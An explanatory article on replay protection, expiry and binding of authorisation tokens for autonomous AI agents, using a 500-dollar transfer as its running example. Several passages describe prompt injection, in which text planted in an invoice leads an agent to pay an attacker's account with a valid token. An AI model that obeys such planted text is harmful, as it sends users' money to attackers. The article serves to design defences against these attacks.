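# Replay protection and expiry of authorisation tokens for autonomous agents

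## What authorisation tokens are and how they get reused

An authorisation token is a signed or otherwise authenticated record that carries a permission from where someone granted it to where a computer acts on it. Web services have relied on such tokens for years. When a user allows one application to read data held in another, the first application presents a token with each request. Autonomous agents, which are programs built around a language model that plan a task and carry it out by calling software tools, depend on tokens in the same way. The person who gave the permission may be unavailable by the time the agent acts, and the receiving service has only the token to show that the action is permitted.

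Replay is the use of an authorisation beyond what the person or service granted, whether too often, too late, by the wrong party or for a different action. It can be an attack or an accident. Replay protection is the set of checks and records that keep use within the grant. Many of its ideas come from work on network protocols in the 1970s and 1980s. The experiments on language-model agents date from 2025 and 2026, and most are reported in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

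### One transfer, from proposal to payment

This example expands slightly on the 500-dollar transfer in the preprint *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026). An agent that handles a small firm's bills reads an invoice and proposes to pay the supplier 500 dollars. No money has moved yet. A proposal is only the name of a tool and a set of arguments (an amount, a source account, a payee), and a language model can produce any number of such proposals.

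The firm's owner sees the proposed transfer on a screen and approves it. An authorisation decision is a judgement that a given action may go ahead, and an approval is an authorisation decision that a person makes. A policy service could have made the decision instead, for example under a rule that allows small payments to known suppliers.

The issuer, the service that creates tokens from decisions, then writes and signs a record of what the owner agreed to. This signed record is the token, and it may also include the agent's identity, an expiry time and a nonce (a value that should work only once). The agent sends the token with its call to the transfer function. A verifier in front of that function checks the token and allows or refuses the call. If the call is allowed, the payment service moves the money and returns an acknowledgement. The payment service is the sink, the component that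 makes the effect lasting; for other actions the sink might be a database or a mail server. At some point in this process, a well-designed system also durably records that the approval's one permitted use has been used up, a step called consumption.

The issuer, the verifier and their shared records make up the authorisation layer. The functions and services that the agent calls make up the tool layer.

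Authentication goes on at several points in this story and settles nothing about the payment. It establishes who is who: that the person at the screen is the owner, that the program asking for a token is the firm's agent. The decision is an event. On a certain morning the owner agreed to one transfer, of one amount, to one supplier. The token is a document about that event, and an issuer can write more than one such document. Xu and colleagues make the separation exact by defining the authorisation without mentioning a token at all:

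$$\alpha = (\sigma, e_u, b)$$

Here $\sigma$ identifies the action (the user it is for, the operation, its complete arguments and the target), $e_u$ is the authenticated event in which the user confirmed it, and $b$ is the execution budget, the number of times the action may run. For the transfer, $b = 1$. Two tokens with different identifiers and valid signatures can represent the same $\alpha$, but the owner has agreed to only one payment.

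### Four failures

The simplest failure is that the same token arrives twice. *A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (Syverson, 1994) describes a malicious case. Ann signs a request to move funds between two accounts and sends it to a machine that checks the signature and makes the transfer. Eve cannot forge Ann's signature, but she can listen on the line, work out which message is the transfer request, and send a copy later. An honest agent can do the same damage. If its connection drops just after it sends a token, it may send the token again, and both copies may get through. Two workers of the same agent may also pick up the same job and present the token at the same instant. If the verifier checks whether the token is spent and then marks it as spent in a separate step, both calls can pass.

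A token can also end up with another holder, in another session, or attached to another action. A thief who copies the 500-dollar token before the agent has used it may present it first, and a strict one-use limit then lets the thief's call through and blocks the agent's. Tokens can also be misused without a thief. An agent may pass its token to a second agent along with part of its work, though the owner's permission covered only the first. A token from a trial session may end up in a live one. An agent may also find a corrected invoice for 550 dollars, change the amount, and attach the token it already holds. If that token authorises any transfer by this agent, the altered call goes through. An attacker can cause the same change by planting text in a document that the agent will read.

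An agent can also use a token for the first time, and for the right action, but too late. Suppose the owner approves a transfer at ten to pay an invoice, and the agent crashes five minutes later. Overnight, the owner pays the invoice by hand. The next morning, another program restarts the agent from its saved state, which includes the token. The owner approved the transfer on the premise that the bill was still open, which is no longer true. Counting uses would not reveal the problem, because the token has not been used yet. This doesn't require an attacker either, though one could cause it by holding a message back and releasing it at a chosen time. Syverson's definition of replay covers that case too, since the original message may never have arrived, making the captured copy the first that the recipient sees.

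In the fourth failure, the issuer creates a new token for an approval that the agent has already spent. The payment service accepts the first token and moves the money, but the acknowledgement is lost. The agent has no evidence that the payment went through, so it asks again. An issuer that tracks only spent tokens has no reason to refuse, so it signs a second token. The supplier now has 1,000 dollars, although the agent has used each token only once. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, a term they use for any issue or execution of an authorisation beyond its budget.

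They also measured how often agents ask again. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, ended each attempt in one of four kinds of uncertainty, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 10,152 runs. The agent proposed an equivalent action a second time in 4,036 of them (39.8%).

| What the agent met after its first call | Runs with an equivalent second proposal |
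|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58.0% |
| Timeout | 46.0% |
| Ambiguous result | 31.0% |
| Delegation or restart | 24.0% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36.0% to 44.0%, so the behaviour does not appear to be specific to one model. These rates do not show how often agents pay a bill twice in ordinary work. Every run included an uncertain outcome, and the experiment did not measure how often acknowledgements go missing in practice. It also counted proposals, and whether a proposal leads to a payment depends on the controls behind it. Asking again is often sensible, because the owner would want the agent to retry if the first transfer had failed. Still, the results show that a designer cannot treat repeated requests as rare events that only an attacker would cause.

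### Why a valid signature stops none of this

An issuer computes a signature from the token's bytes and a secret key. The verifier checks the signature against those bytes, usually with a matching public key, and the check either passes or fails. The result depends only on these inputs, so a copy of the token, which has the same bytes, passes every time. It passes whoever sends it, because the signature ties the content to the issuer, not to the sender. It still passes the next morning, after the owner has paid the bill by hand. The reissued token also passes, because the issuer signed it.

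Signatures remain necessary because without one, an agent or a thief could write in a larger amount or a later expiry. If the token fully describes the action, the signature lets the verifier trust that description and compare it with the call it receives. That comparison is a separate step from verifying the signature, as are checking whether the token has expired, checking who is presenting it, and searching records of past use. A verifier that skips these steps will accept all the bad transfers above, even if it verifies signatures correctly.

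### Needham and Schroeder, Denning and Sacco

Protocol designers knew about this problem long before people used agents to pay bills. In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) set out to let two computers, A and B, open a private conversation with the help of a server that shares a secret key with each of them. They assumed that an intruder could copy, alter and resend messages on every line.

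Their protocol has five messages. A sends the server B's name and a nonce. The server generates a new conversation key, $CK$, and replies with the nonce, B's name, $CK$ and an encrypted packet for B, all encrypted with A's secret key. A forwards the packet to B. The packet, $\{CK, A\}^{K_B}$, is encrypted with B's secret key, $K_B$, so only B can open it. B then encrypts a nonce of its own with $CK$ and sends it to A, and A returns that nonce minus one.

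The sealed packet does much the same job as a modern token. A trusted server makes it, A carries it but cannot change it, and B acts on it. A can tell that the server's answer is new because it contains A's own nonce. But Needham and Schroeder saw that B cannot tell whether the packet is new unless it remembers, indefinitely, every key that A has used before. The last two messages address this, because an intruder who resends an old packet without knowing the old $CK$ cannot read B's nonce and so cannot answer.

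Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Maria Sacco considered what happens if the old key leaks. An intruder who recorded the packet and later obtained its key can resend the packet, decrypt B's nonce and reply correctly. B will take the intruder for A, because the packet is genuine apart from its age. *Authentication Revisited*, a later note that Needham co-wrote, summarises the criticism as being that the enemy could continue the impersonation indefinitely. *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols* (1981) proposed that the server include the time in the packet, making it $\{CK, A, T\}^{K_B}$. B compares $T$ with its own clock and refuses anything too old. The timestamp also removes the need for the closing exchange of nonces, and the version in the Security Protocols Open Repository's *Denning-Sacco shared key* needs three messages instead of the original five. However, B's clock must roughly agree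 with the server's, and Needham and Schroeder had considered it a merit of their design that it relied on no single network clock.

Syverson later showed which replays each kind of fix stops. Freshness checks catch messages replayed from earlier sessions, but miss those carried between two sessions open at the same time, because both are fresh. Tying each message to its session stops that attack, but not a replay within a single session. Binding the sender's and recipient's names to a message prevents it from being misdirected, but not from reaching the right recipient late. Agent tokens have the same gaps, so a five-minute expiry doesn't stop a thief who needs the token for only one minute.

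### Stolen tokens in use: the Salesloft Drift breach

Salesloft, a sales software company, sells Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies had used OAuth to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. OAuth is a standard that lets one application act on a user's account in another with a token instead of the user's password. Drift held these tokens.

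Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, and Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting service GitHub and downloaded material from several repositories. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon Web Services cloud environment, took customers' OAuth tokens, and used them to reach customers' data. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained why it kept the tokens in that environment.

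*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, describes how the intruder used the tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder exported large volumes of data from Salesforce and searched it for more credentials, including passwords and Amazon access keys. On 9 August, the intruder also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

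This breach corresponds to use by another holder in the transfer example. The tokens gave standing access and permitted many uses, so a single-use rule would not have suited them. Salesforce's core platform accepted valid tokens from the wrong party, and the investigators do not attribute the breach to a flaw in the platform.

Shorter token lifetimes would have helped somewhat. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to set session timeouts so that a compromised session ends sooner, and a token that had expired before 8 August would have been useless. But the stolen material included refresh tokens, which an application exchanges for new access tokens when old ones expire. Limiting access tokens to an hour does little against a thief who can use refresh tokens to get new ones, and a script can export a lot of data in an hour anyway. Expiry also achieves little while the intruder can return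 to the store and collect the current tokens.

Binding each token to a private key held by its legitimate user addresses the fault more directly. The verifier then accepts a token only from a party that proves, on each request, that it has that key, so the copied tokens alone would have been useless on the intruder's machines. Those machines were easy to tell apart from Drift's. Of the 20 network addresses that Larsen and colleagues list, 18 are exit points of Tor, an anonymising network, while Clari/Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses. Even accepting Drift tokens only from those known addresses, a crude form of holder binding, would have blocked the Tor traffic.

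Where the private key is stored matters a great deal. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) notes that the tokens were stored on Salesloft's side of the connection, so whoever broke into that environment could also reach the customers' Salesforce data. A private key in the same store would probably have been stolen with the tokens. If Drift had kept the key in hardware that signs requests and never releases the key, the intruder could have used the tokens only from inside Drift's systems, and only while the break-in lasted.

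## Nonces, counters and challenges

A copied token passes the signature check, so to refuse it the verifier needs a value in the token or the surrounding request that it can compare with its own records. This value, called a nonce, is usually a random identifier that the issuer writes into the token, a number that increases with every message, or a fresh value that the verifier sends out and must receive back. The three kinds differ in what the verifier must store and in how they fail.

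### Random identifiers

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015), published as RFC 7519, defines a widely used format for signed tokens. A token contains named fields called claims, and the "jti" claim holds the token's identifier. The issuer generates a long random number, writes it into "jti" and signs the token. The agent sends the token with its call. The verifier checks the signature and then searches its record of accepted identifiers. If the identifier is already there, the verifier refuses the call; if not, it records the identifier and allows the call. The scheme adds no messages beyond the agent's call.

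Including a "jti" (token identifier) in a token prevents replay only if the verifier checks whether that identifier has been used before. The JSON Web Token standard (Jones et al., RFC 7519) makes the claim optional, and none of its ten validation steps includes this check. A library can therefore follow the standard fully and still accept the same token repeatedly.

The signature or proof also has to cover the identifier. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) is a preprint in which an agent proves its permission with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. It explains that if the proof did not cover the nonce, an attacker could attach a new nonce to an old proof, and the verifier would find no record of that nonce.

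Two random identifiers can coincide. Among $n$ tokens there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and the $b$-bit identifiers in any one pair match with probability $1/2^b$. As long as the result is small, the chance of at least one match is therefore about

$$p \approx \frac{n^2}{2^{b+1}}$$

Among a billion tokens with random 64-bit identifiers, the probability that at least two share an identifier is about $10^{18}/2^{65}$, or 0.027. With 128 bits it is about $1.5 \times 10^{-21}$. Jones requires a negligible probability of accidental reuse. At that volume, 128 bits clearly meets this requirement, but 64 bits probably doesn't. These estimates assume a sound random generator. An issuer that restarts its generator from a saved state may repeat identifiers of any length.

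A collision makes the verifier refuse a legitimate token. If tokens for two different payments share an identifier, the verifier accepts the first, records the identifier, and refuses the second as already used, so one supplier waits until the agent obtains another token. A collision doesn't let a replay through, because it never removes an identifier from the record. Collisions can also occur when two issuers number their tokens independently, and Jones requires applications with several issuers to prevent this. A verifier can avoid the problem by storing the issuer's name with each identifier.

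Wrongly refusing a payment usually does less harm than paying twice. With an emergency stop, refusal can be the more dangerous mistake, since stopping a robot twice does no harm. RCAN's *Replay Attack Prevention*, part of a specification for controlling robots, therefore makes an exception for emergency stops. A robot must obey one that is less than ten seconds old even if it has seen the message's identifier before, in which case it also logs the duplicate.

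The verifier has to keep an identifier for every token it has accepted, for as long as that token could still pass. The textbook chapter *Authentication Protocols* notes that a great many identifiers could accumulate, and suggests adding a timestamp so that nonces need to be unique only within a certain period. If the verifier keeps the record only in memory, a restart empties it and every unexpired token works again. Parallel verifiers with separate records will each accept the same token once. Even with one shared record, the search and the write have to happen as a single step. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), another preprint, does this with an atomic check-and-set, which no other request can interrupt. Tokens can arrive in any order.

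### Counters

A counter also needs no additional message, and it takes much less memory because the verifier stores only one number per sender. The sender, which may be an issuer numbering its tokens or an agent numbering its requests, adds one to its counter for each message and signs the new number with the rest of the message. The verifier stores the highest number it has accepted from that sender. It refuses any message with an equal or lower number, and updates the stored number when it accepts a higher one.

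*PACE* (2026), a preprint on agents that call tools, has a similar rule in which each accepted certificate advances the verifier's stored state by exactly one. Its argument is a proof from stated assumptions and includes a separate one-use rule at the component that executes the call. Without that rule, someone could replay an issued token while the first call was still running.

The highest-value rule works badly when messages overtake each other. If message 42 arrives before message 41, the verifier refuses 41, though nobody has replayed anything. IPsec, a family of protocols that protects internet traffic between machines, meets this constantly, because networks deliver packets out of order. Kent (2005), in *IP Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)*, therefore has the receiver keep a sliding window, a short list of which recent numbers have arrived. In the notation of Zhang and Tsou (2012),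 in *IPsec Anti-Replay Algorithm without Bit Shifting*, a window of size $W$ runs from $W_B$ to $W_T$, where $W_T$ is the highest authenticated number so far and

$$W_B = W_T - W + 1$$

The receiver refuses any number below the window's bottom edge, $W_B$. Inside the window, it accepts each number only once. A number above the top edge, $W_T$, is new, so the receiver accepts it and moves the window up until that number is the top edge.

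If the receiver uses a window of four and has accepted 7, 8 and 10 while 9 is still on its way, the window covers 7 to 10.

| Arriving number | Window on arrival | Sliding window | Highest-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7–10 | Accept | Refuse |
| 9 (copy) | 7–10 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 12 | 7–10 | Accept | Accept |
| 11 | 9–12 | Accept | Refuse |
| 8 (copy) | 9–12 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 17 | 9–12 | Accept | Accept |
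| 13 | 14–17 | Refuse | Refuse |

The last row shows that the window can make the receiver refuse a genuine packet. Packet 13 has never arrived before, but the receiver no longer has a record for that number and must treat it as a possible copy. A larger window makes such refusals rarer. Kent requires support for a window of at least 32 numbers and recommends 64 as the default.

A receiver may compare a packet's number with its window before it checks the packet's integrity, so that it can discard copies without computing the integrity check. But it may move the window only after the integrity check has passed. Otherwise an attacker could send one forged packet with a very high number, and the receiver would reject all the real packets numbered below it.

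If a verifier loses its record of the highest number it has accepted when it restarts, it will accept old messages again. A sender that loses its count starts again from 1, and the verifier refuses its messages until their numbers pass the highest already accepted. IPsec normally avoids both problems by changing keys. When two machines set up a new association, they agree on a new key and set both counters to zero, so packets from before the restart fail the integrity check. A key that an administrator installed by hand is not replaced automatically. Kent advises against offering replay protection in that case, and requires anyone who does use it to preserve the sender's counter across reboots until the key is replaced.

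Counters are harder to use when several senders share them. IPsec cannot synchronise counters among senders that share a security association, so its replay protection is unavailable to them. Agents have the same problem on blockchains that number each account's transactions. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) points out that an agent, its operator and another automated process may all send from one account and pick the same number by accident, and that an attacker can make these collisions worse. The preprint recommends that a single component assign the numbers for each account.

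Parallel processing at one end also disturbs the order. Zhang and Tsou found a window of 64 or even 128 numbers too small for a processor whose many cores take different amounts of time to process each packet. Alternatively, each stream of traffic can have its own counter. Cisco documents a router that divides its traffic into eight number spaces, each with its own highest number, so that a configured window of 1,024 leaves 128 for each space. The same approach would suit an agent with eight workers, provided that no worker uses another's number space.

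### Challenges

With a challenge, the verifier chooses the value:

1. The agent tells the verifier that it wants to make a call.
2. The verifier generates an unpredictable value, stores it and sends it to the agent.
3. The agent signs the value together with the details of the call, and sends the result with its token.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that it is still waiting for this value. It deletes the value and allows the call.

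Needham and Schroeder's last two messages worked this way, with B as the verifier. A challenge-response exchange takes three messages before the verifier can act, whereas an identifier or a counter takes one, so it is awkward for systems built around a single message. For example, *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, has to add a round trip to a certificate request to fetch the nonce. DPoP, an OAuth extension described in the next section, also lets a server supply a value for the client to sign.

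In return, the verifier stores only the challenges that are still open. It can delete each one when the answer arrives, or after a short wait if none does. A restart is much less dangerous. The verifier loses its open challenges and rejects the answers to them, so the agents have to ask again. It also rejects old answers, because their values match no open challenge. Answers can arrive in any order, since each one identifies its challenge. With parallel verifiers, an answer may reach a machine that did not issue the challenge, and that machine will reject it unless the verifiers share their list of open challenges. If they do, checking and deleting a value must again be one step.

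Challenge-response protection depends on the challenge being unpredictable. An attacker who can guess a future challenge can send it to the agent in advance, keep the signed response and present it when the verifier issues that challenge. The identifier in a "jti" claim only needs to be unique.

A token alone can't contain the answer to a challenge, because the issuer signed the token before the challenge existed. The agent must either sign the challenge with its own key or take it to the issuer and get a new token that includes the challenge.

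Even then, the permission behind a new answer may be old. An agent can answer a one-second-old challenge while presenting a week-old approval. Similarly, according to the IETF draft, a fresh nonce does not mean that a device has measured all of its software again. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment* (2025), a design record for a toolkit that governs agents, identified the same gap in the toolkit's handshake, where a challenge tied the response to one exchange without showing that the evidence in it was recent.

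### A rising timestamp on drones

MAVLink is a protocol that drones and ground stations use to exchange commands and status reports. Version 2 lets senders sign messages, using a timestamp as the counter. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes a 13-byte block at the end of each signed message: one byte for a link number, six for the timestamp and six for a signature computed from the rest of the message and a shared secret key. The timestamp counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015. Each message's timestamp must be at least one unit higher than the last on the same stream, so if a sender averages more than 100,000 messages a second, its timestamps get ahead of real time.

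The receiver stores the latest timestamp for each stream (a combination of system, component and link) and refuses any message in that stream with an earlier one. If it has no record for a stream, it accepts a first message whose timestamp is at most one minute behind its own. When a correctly signed message carries a later timestamp than the receiver's own, the receiver adopts that timestamp.

MAVLink calls for refusing a message if its timestamp is "smaller" than the previous one. Read literally, this rule allows an exact copy of the latest message, since the timestamps are equal. The Rust code in Docs.rs' *mavlink-core 0.18.0* prevents this by refusing equal timestamps too.

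The link number stops an attacker from recording a command, such as an order to disarm the drone, on one radio channel and playing it back on another. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* explains that this works only if all channels share one table of timestamps. The guide also describes a failure that can occur with parallel workers. If two ground stations controlling the same drone choose the same link number, the drone refuses many correctly signed messages because the other station has already sent a later timestamp. The table holds 16 streams by default, and the drone refuses new ones once it is full.

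MAVLink has no sliding window. One participant in a drone developers' forum discussion, *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order*, passed on a proposal to accept messages about ten seconds late. The respondent preferred to discard them on ordinary radio links and to use acknowledgements and resending for commands that must arrive. A resent command gets a new timestamp, so the signing layer will accept both copies if the original also arrived.

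In practice, replay protection is weakest after a restart. MAVLink advises devices to save the timestamp at least once a minute and to restart from the saved value or the system clock, whichever is later. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the manual of a widely used autopilot, describes software that saves the timestamp only when someone installs a key and at an orderly shutdown. But most operators switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the saved value usually stays at the time of the last key installation, perhaps months earlier. Until the drone learns the current time, an attacker could replay messages recorded since that installation, in their original order, and the drone would treat each one as new.

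Learning the time from GPS brings a different risk, because the signature on a MAVLink message does not protect the GPS signal. In the peer-reviewed paper *Timestamp Manipulation-Based GPS Spoofing Attacks on the MAVLink 2.0 Protocol*, Colton, Oracevic and Dilek (2025) used manipulated GPS time to attack the scheme without the secret key, both in simulation and on hardware. The protocol's rules suggest one way false time could do damage. A drone that has accepted a future date will refuse a new ground station with the correct date until the station adopts the false date too.

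### Memory outside the token

A token does not change when an agent uses it, so any record of its use must be kept elsewhere. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* concludes that replay resistance depends on records that the gateway keeps and updates, even when every request carries a zero-knowledge proof. The proof can show that a nonce belongs to a request, but not whether the gateway has already accepted that nonce.

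Storing used nonces also detects only the reuse of a nonce. In one experiment in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a preprint on a system without nonce-based replay prevention, an agent requested the same transfer from the same account ten times. Each request had its own signature and challenge value, so a nonce check would have found no replay. The system instead looked for repetition in the pattern of requests. A nonce protects against reuse only if some component has a record of accepting it, or has just issued it and is waiting for the answer.

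## Binding a token to one action, one holder and one recipient

A nonce limits how often an agent can use a token, but not what the agent uses it for. Suppose the owner approves the 500-dollar transfer, and the issuer writes a token with an expiry time, a nonce and the permission "payments: write". The invoice contains planted text that tells the agent to pay a different account, so the agent changes the payee and attaches the token. The verifier finds a valid signature, an unexpired token, an unused nonce and a permission that covers payments. It allows the call and records the nonce, and the money goes to the attacker. When the agent later tries to pay the supplier, the verifier refuses because the token has already been used, as the one-use limit requires.

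*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, an experimental draft, traces this kind of failure to permissions that belong to a role and persist across everything the agent does. Whoever takes over the agent gets all of the role's permissions. To prevent this, the issuer has to write more of the owner's decision into the token, so that the verifier can check the call against it.

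### What the token needs to contain

The most important addition is an action digest. A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. The issuer first rewrites the approved action $a$ (the operation, its complete arguments and its target) in a standard form, a step called canonicalisation. It then hashes the result:

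$$d = H(\mathrm{canon}(a))$$

The issuer includes $d$ in the signed token. When a call arrives, the verifier performs the same two steps on that call and compares the result with $d$. The attacker's account number gives a different digest, so the verifier refuses the call.

The verifier has to hash the call it is about to run. Thallapelly (2026), who proposes the token format *OASNT*, warns that hashing a description that arrived with the token adds no security, because this only confirms that the token matches the description sent with it.

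The digest also protects only the fields it includes. If the issuer hashes the amount and the payee but not the source account, the agent can draw the same 500 dollars from the payroll account. The security proof in *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on agents that act with a user's credentials, therefore requires the description of an action to include every field that can affect the authority the call exercises.

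The token should also name its recipient. Suppose the firm uses two payment services that both accept tokens from its issuer, and someone has broken into one of them. When that service receives the token, the intruder can present it to the other service, which has no record of its nonce, and the supplier gets paid twice. An audience field (the "aud" claim in a JSON Web Token) names the service for which the issuer made the token, so the other service can refuse it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, report that many deployments have found audience restriction too cumbersome.

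Some prefer to bind the token to a private key that only its holder has, as in the remedy for the Drift breach. This also stops a second agent from using the token if the first agent passed it on without the key. An issuer can also add a session identifier, which the section on session-bound approvals covers.

So far the token identifies the action the software will take, but the owner approved text on a screen. If a fault or an attacker made the two differ, the action digest would bind the token to a payment that the owner never saw. Thallapelly therefore has the approver's device sign a second digest, the display digest, computed from the text it showed. The verifier regenerates the text from the call it is about to run, computes its digest and compares the two. In one of the draft's test cases, the verifier must refuse a payment that matches the action digest because the display digest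 was computed from different text.

The display digest can't prove that the owner read the text, or that the phone's operating system displayed it accurately. It also doesn't make the text informative. The draft's example screen shows "payee: acct_9", and an owner could easily approve the wrong account number.

### When two descriptions count as the same action

Suppose the owner has approved a transfer with the amount "500.00" and the payee "acct_9". In Thallapelly's format, the canonical form is the name of the action followed by its parameters in sorted order:

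`payment.transfer|amount=500.00&payee=acct_9`

Uniform serialisation means that every program produces the same bytes from the same data. It resolves only some of the cases a verifier will meet.

| Call that arrives | Should the digest match? | Does it match under uniform serialisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Same values, payee listed first | Yes | Yes |
| Amount written as "500" | Yes | No |
| Payee given as "Acme", the firm's name for acct_9 | Yes | No |
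| Payee changed to acct_7 | No | No |

Thallapelly requires programs to sort parameter names by their UTF-8 bytes, because some programming languages compare UTF-16 units by default, which puts certain rare characters in a different order. The signing device must also stop with an error if an action contains the same parameter name twice.

Separators inside values are more dangerous. Imagine that the transfer function has two optional parameters, a reference and a repeat interval. One call has the odd reference "June&repeat=monthly" and no repeat interval. Another has the reference "June" and the repeat interval "monthly". If the program simply joins the pieces together, both calls give the same string:

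`payment.transfer|amount=500.00&payee=acct_9&reference=June&repeat=monthly`

An approval for the single payment would then also cover the monthly one. Thallapelly's format prevents this by putting a backslash before any separator inside a value, so the first call's reference becomes `June\&repeat\=monthly`.

If equivalent calls give different digests, the verifier refuses a payment that the owner approved, and the agent has to resend the call in its original form or get another token. If different actions give the same digest, the verifier lets through a payment that nobody approved. A stronger hash function doesn't prevent this, as Yu and colleagues point out, because the function receives identical bytes for both actions. A designer who is unsure whether two forms are equivalent should usually let their digests differ.

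That advice applies to comparing a call with a token. It can backfire when the issuer also uses digests to detect repeat requests for a payment the agent has already made. The issuer would then treat "500" and "500.00" as separate payments and might sign a token for each. The section on retries gives measured rates for these errors.

Uniform serialisation can't determine which forms are equivalent, because that depends on what a field means. "500" and "500.00" are the same amount of money, but as invoice references they may identify two different invoices. Somebody has to write a rule for each field of each tool, such as converting every amount to whole cents and always stating the currency.

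Aliases are harder, because the account an alias refers to is stored in the firm's address book and can change. Suppose the owner approves a payment to "Acme" and the digest covers only that name. An attacker then edits the address book so that "Acme" points to acct_7. The call's bytes are unchanged, so the digest still matches, but the money goes to acct_7. It is safer to look up the account before the approval, show the owner both the name and the number, and hash the number. Yu and colleagues similarly require, for every action, that nothing affecting the call's authority enter between approval and execution. But according to its documentation, *sudp*, a software library that implements their protocol, leaves the translation of tool calls into canonical operations to a separate adapter for each tool, so anyone who adopts the library still has to write those translation rules.

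### DPoP

DPoP is a published OAuth standard, RFC 9449, for binding a token to its holder. For the transfer, it works as follows:

1. The agent generates a key pair and asks the authorisation server, which is OAuth's issuer, for a token. It includes a proof signed with its private key.
2. The server links the token to the agent's public key, for example by writing a hash of that key into the token.
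3. For each call, the agent signs a new proof and sends it with the token. The proof is a small JSON Web Token that contains the public key and the claims in the table below.
4. The payment service checks the signature on the proof and compares the claims with the request. It also confirms that the public key in the proof is the one linked to the token.

| Claim in the proof | Content | Misuse that the check prevents |
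|---|---|---|
| `htm`, `htu` | HTTP method and address of the request | Using the proof at another service or for another kind of request |
| `iat` | Time of creation | Using an old proof |
| `jti` | Identifier unique to the proof | Using the proof twice, if the service records identifiers |
| `ath` | Hash of the access token | Using the proof with a different token |

A thief who has only the token can't produce a proof, because that requires the private key. An intruder at one payment service also lacks the key, and any proof captured there contains that service's address, so the intruder can't use the token at another service. Fett and colleagues therefore consider holder binding more robust than audience restriction. But a service that doesn't support DPoP would probably accept the token without any proof.

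The protection doesn't stop the legitimate agent from repeating a request. Fett and colleagues recommend that a client create a new proof for every attempt, even when retrying after a network error. If an acknowledgement is lost, the agent's second request therefore carries a valid new proof, and the payment service can pay the supplier twice even if it records every proof it accepts.

The proof also doesn't cover the request body, which usually contains a payment's amount and payee, or the query string, the part of the address after the question mark. Fett and colleagues left these out to keep DPoP simple and to avoid the difficulty of putting HTTP messages into a standard form. They rely on TLS, the encryption that protects web connections, to stop outsiders from altering a request on the way. TLS is little help when the agent has followed planted instructions, because the agent writes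 the wrong payee into the request before encryption and then signs a valid proof. The standard allows additional claims in a proof, so a deployment could add a digest of the body or of the action.

Whoever controls the agent's machine can also create proofs in advance by giving them future dates. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates proofs on a bank computer and copies them to another machine, where the bank's audit controls don't apply. The service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has recently issued. Unlike the challenges in the previous section, this value can appear in several proofs, so the service still has to record each proof's `jti`.

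### SUDP

With DPoP, the agent holds both the token and the key. SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol of Yu and colleagues, gives it neither. The credential that the payment service accepts stays with a custodian, a program outside the agent's control. The agent makes its ordinary call with a placeholder where the credential would go, and the custodian's side turns the call into a canonical operation:

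$$o = (\mathit{act}, \mathit{bind}, \mathit{valid})$$

Here $\mathit{act}$ contains the type of operation, the credential to use and the detailed limits, such as the amount and payee. $\mathit{bind}$ names the party that may redeem the approval and, if the operation releases a secret, the party that may receive it. $\mathit{valid}$ contains the expiry time and the execution budget. The protocol then continues:

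1. The custodian generates a random value $r$ that works once and only for a few minutes. It sends $o$ and $r$ to the owner's device.
2. The device displays $o$. If the owner approves, the device's authenticator (a passkey, for example) signs $\beta = H(\mathit{label} \,\|\, r \,\|\, H(o))$, where $\|$ joins values together and the label marks the purpose of the signature. The authenticator also produces a value from which the device derives a key for unlocking the stored credential.
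3. The device sends the custodian a grant, which contains $o$, $r$, the signature and that key, over a channel that the agent can't read.
4. The custodian deletes $r$, checks the expiry time and the named redeemer, recomputes $\beta$ from the operation it received, and verifies the signature.
5. It unlocks the credential, makes the payment and returns only the result to the agent.

The signed value combines a digest of the action, $H(o)$, with a challenge, $r$. If anyone changes the payee after the approval, $H(o)$ changes and the signature check fails. If anyone resends an old grant, the custodian no longer has its $r$. An attacker who breaks into the agent finds no credential to copy. The agent needs no key of its own, because only the custodian can redeem the grant.

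Yu and colleagues prove by hand, though not yet with automated proof tools, that an attacker who controls both the agent and the network cannot obtain the credential or cause an operation the owner did not authorise. The proof assumes that $o$ includes every relevant field, that the owner's device displays $o$ faithfully, and that $o$ and the content it commits to fully determine what the custodian does. The problems with aliases and amounts all arise when one of these assumptions fails. The *sudp* library leaves the display to whoever deploys it.

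An attacker can still make the agent propose a harmful payment, and SUDP does not stop it if the owner approves. The owner can also sign a grant with an unlimited execution budget, which Yu and colleagues suggest for low-risk repeated actions such as reading an inbox. Protection then depends mostly on the limits in $\mathit{act}$. The section on retries covers what happens when the owner signs a second grant for a payment that has already gone through.

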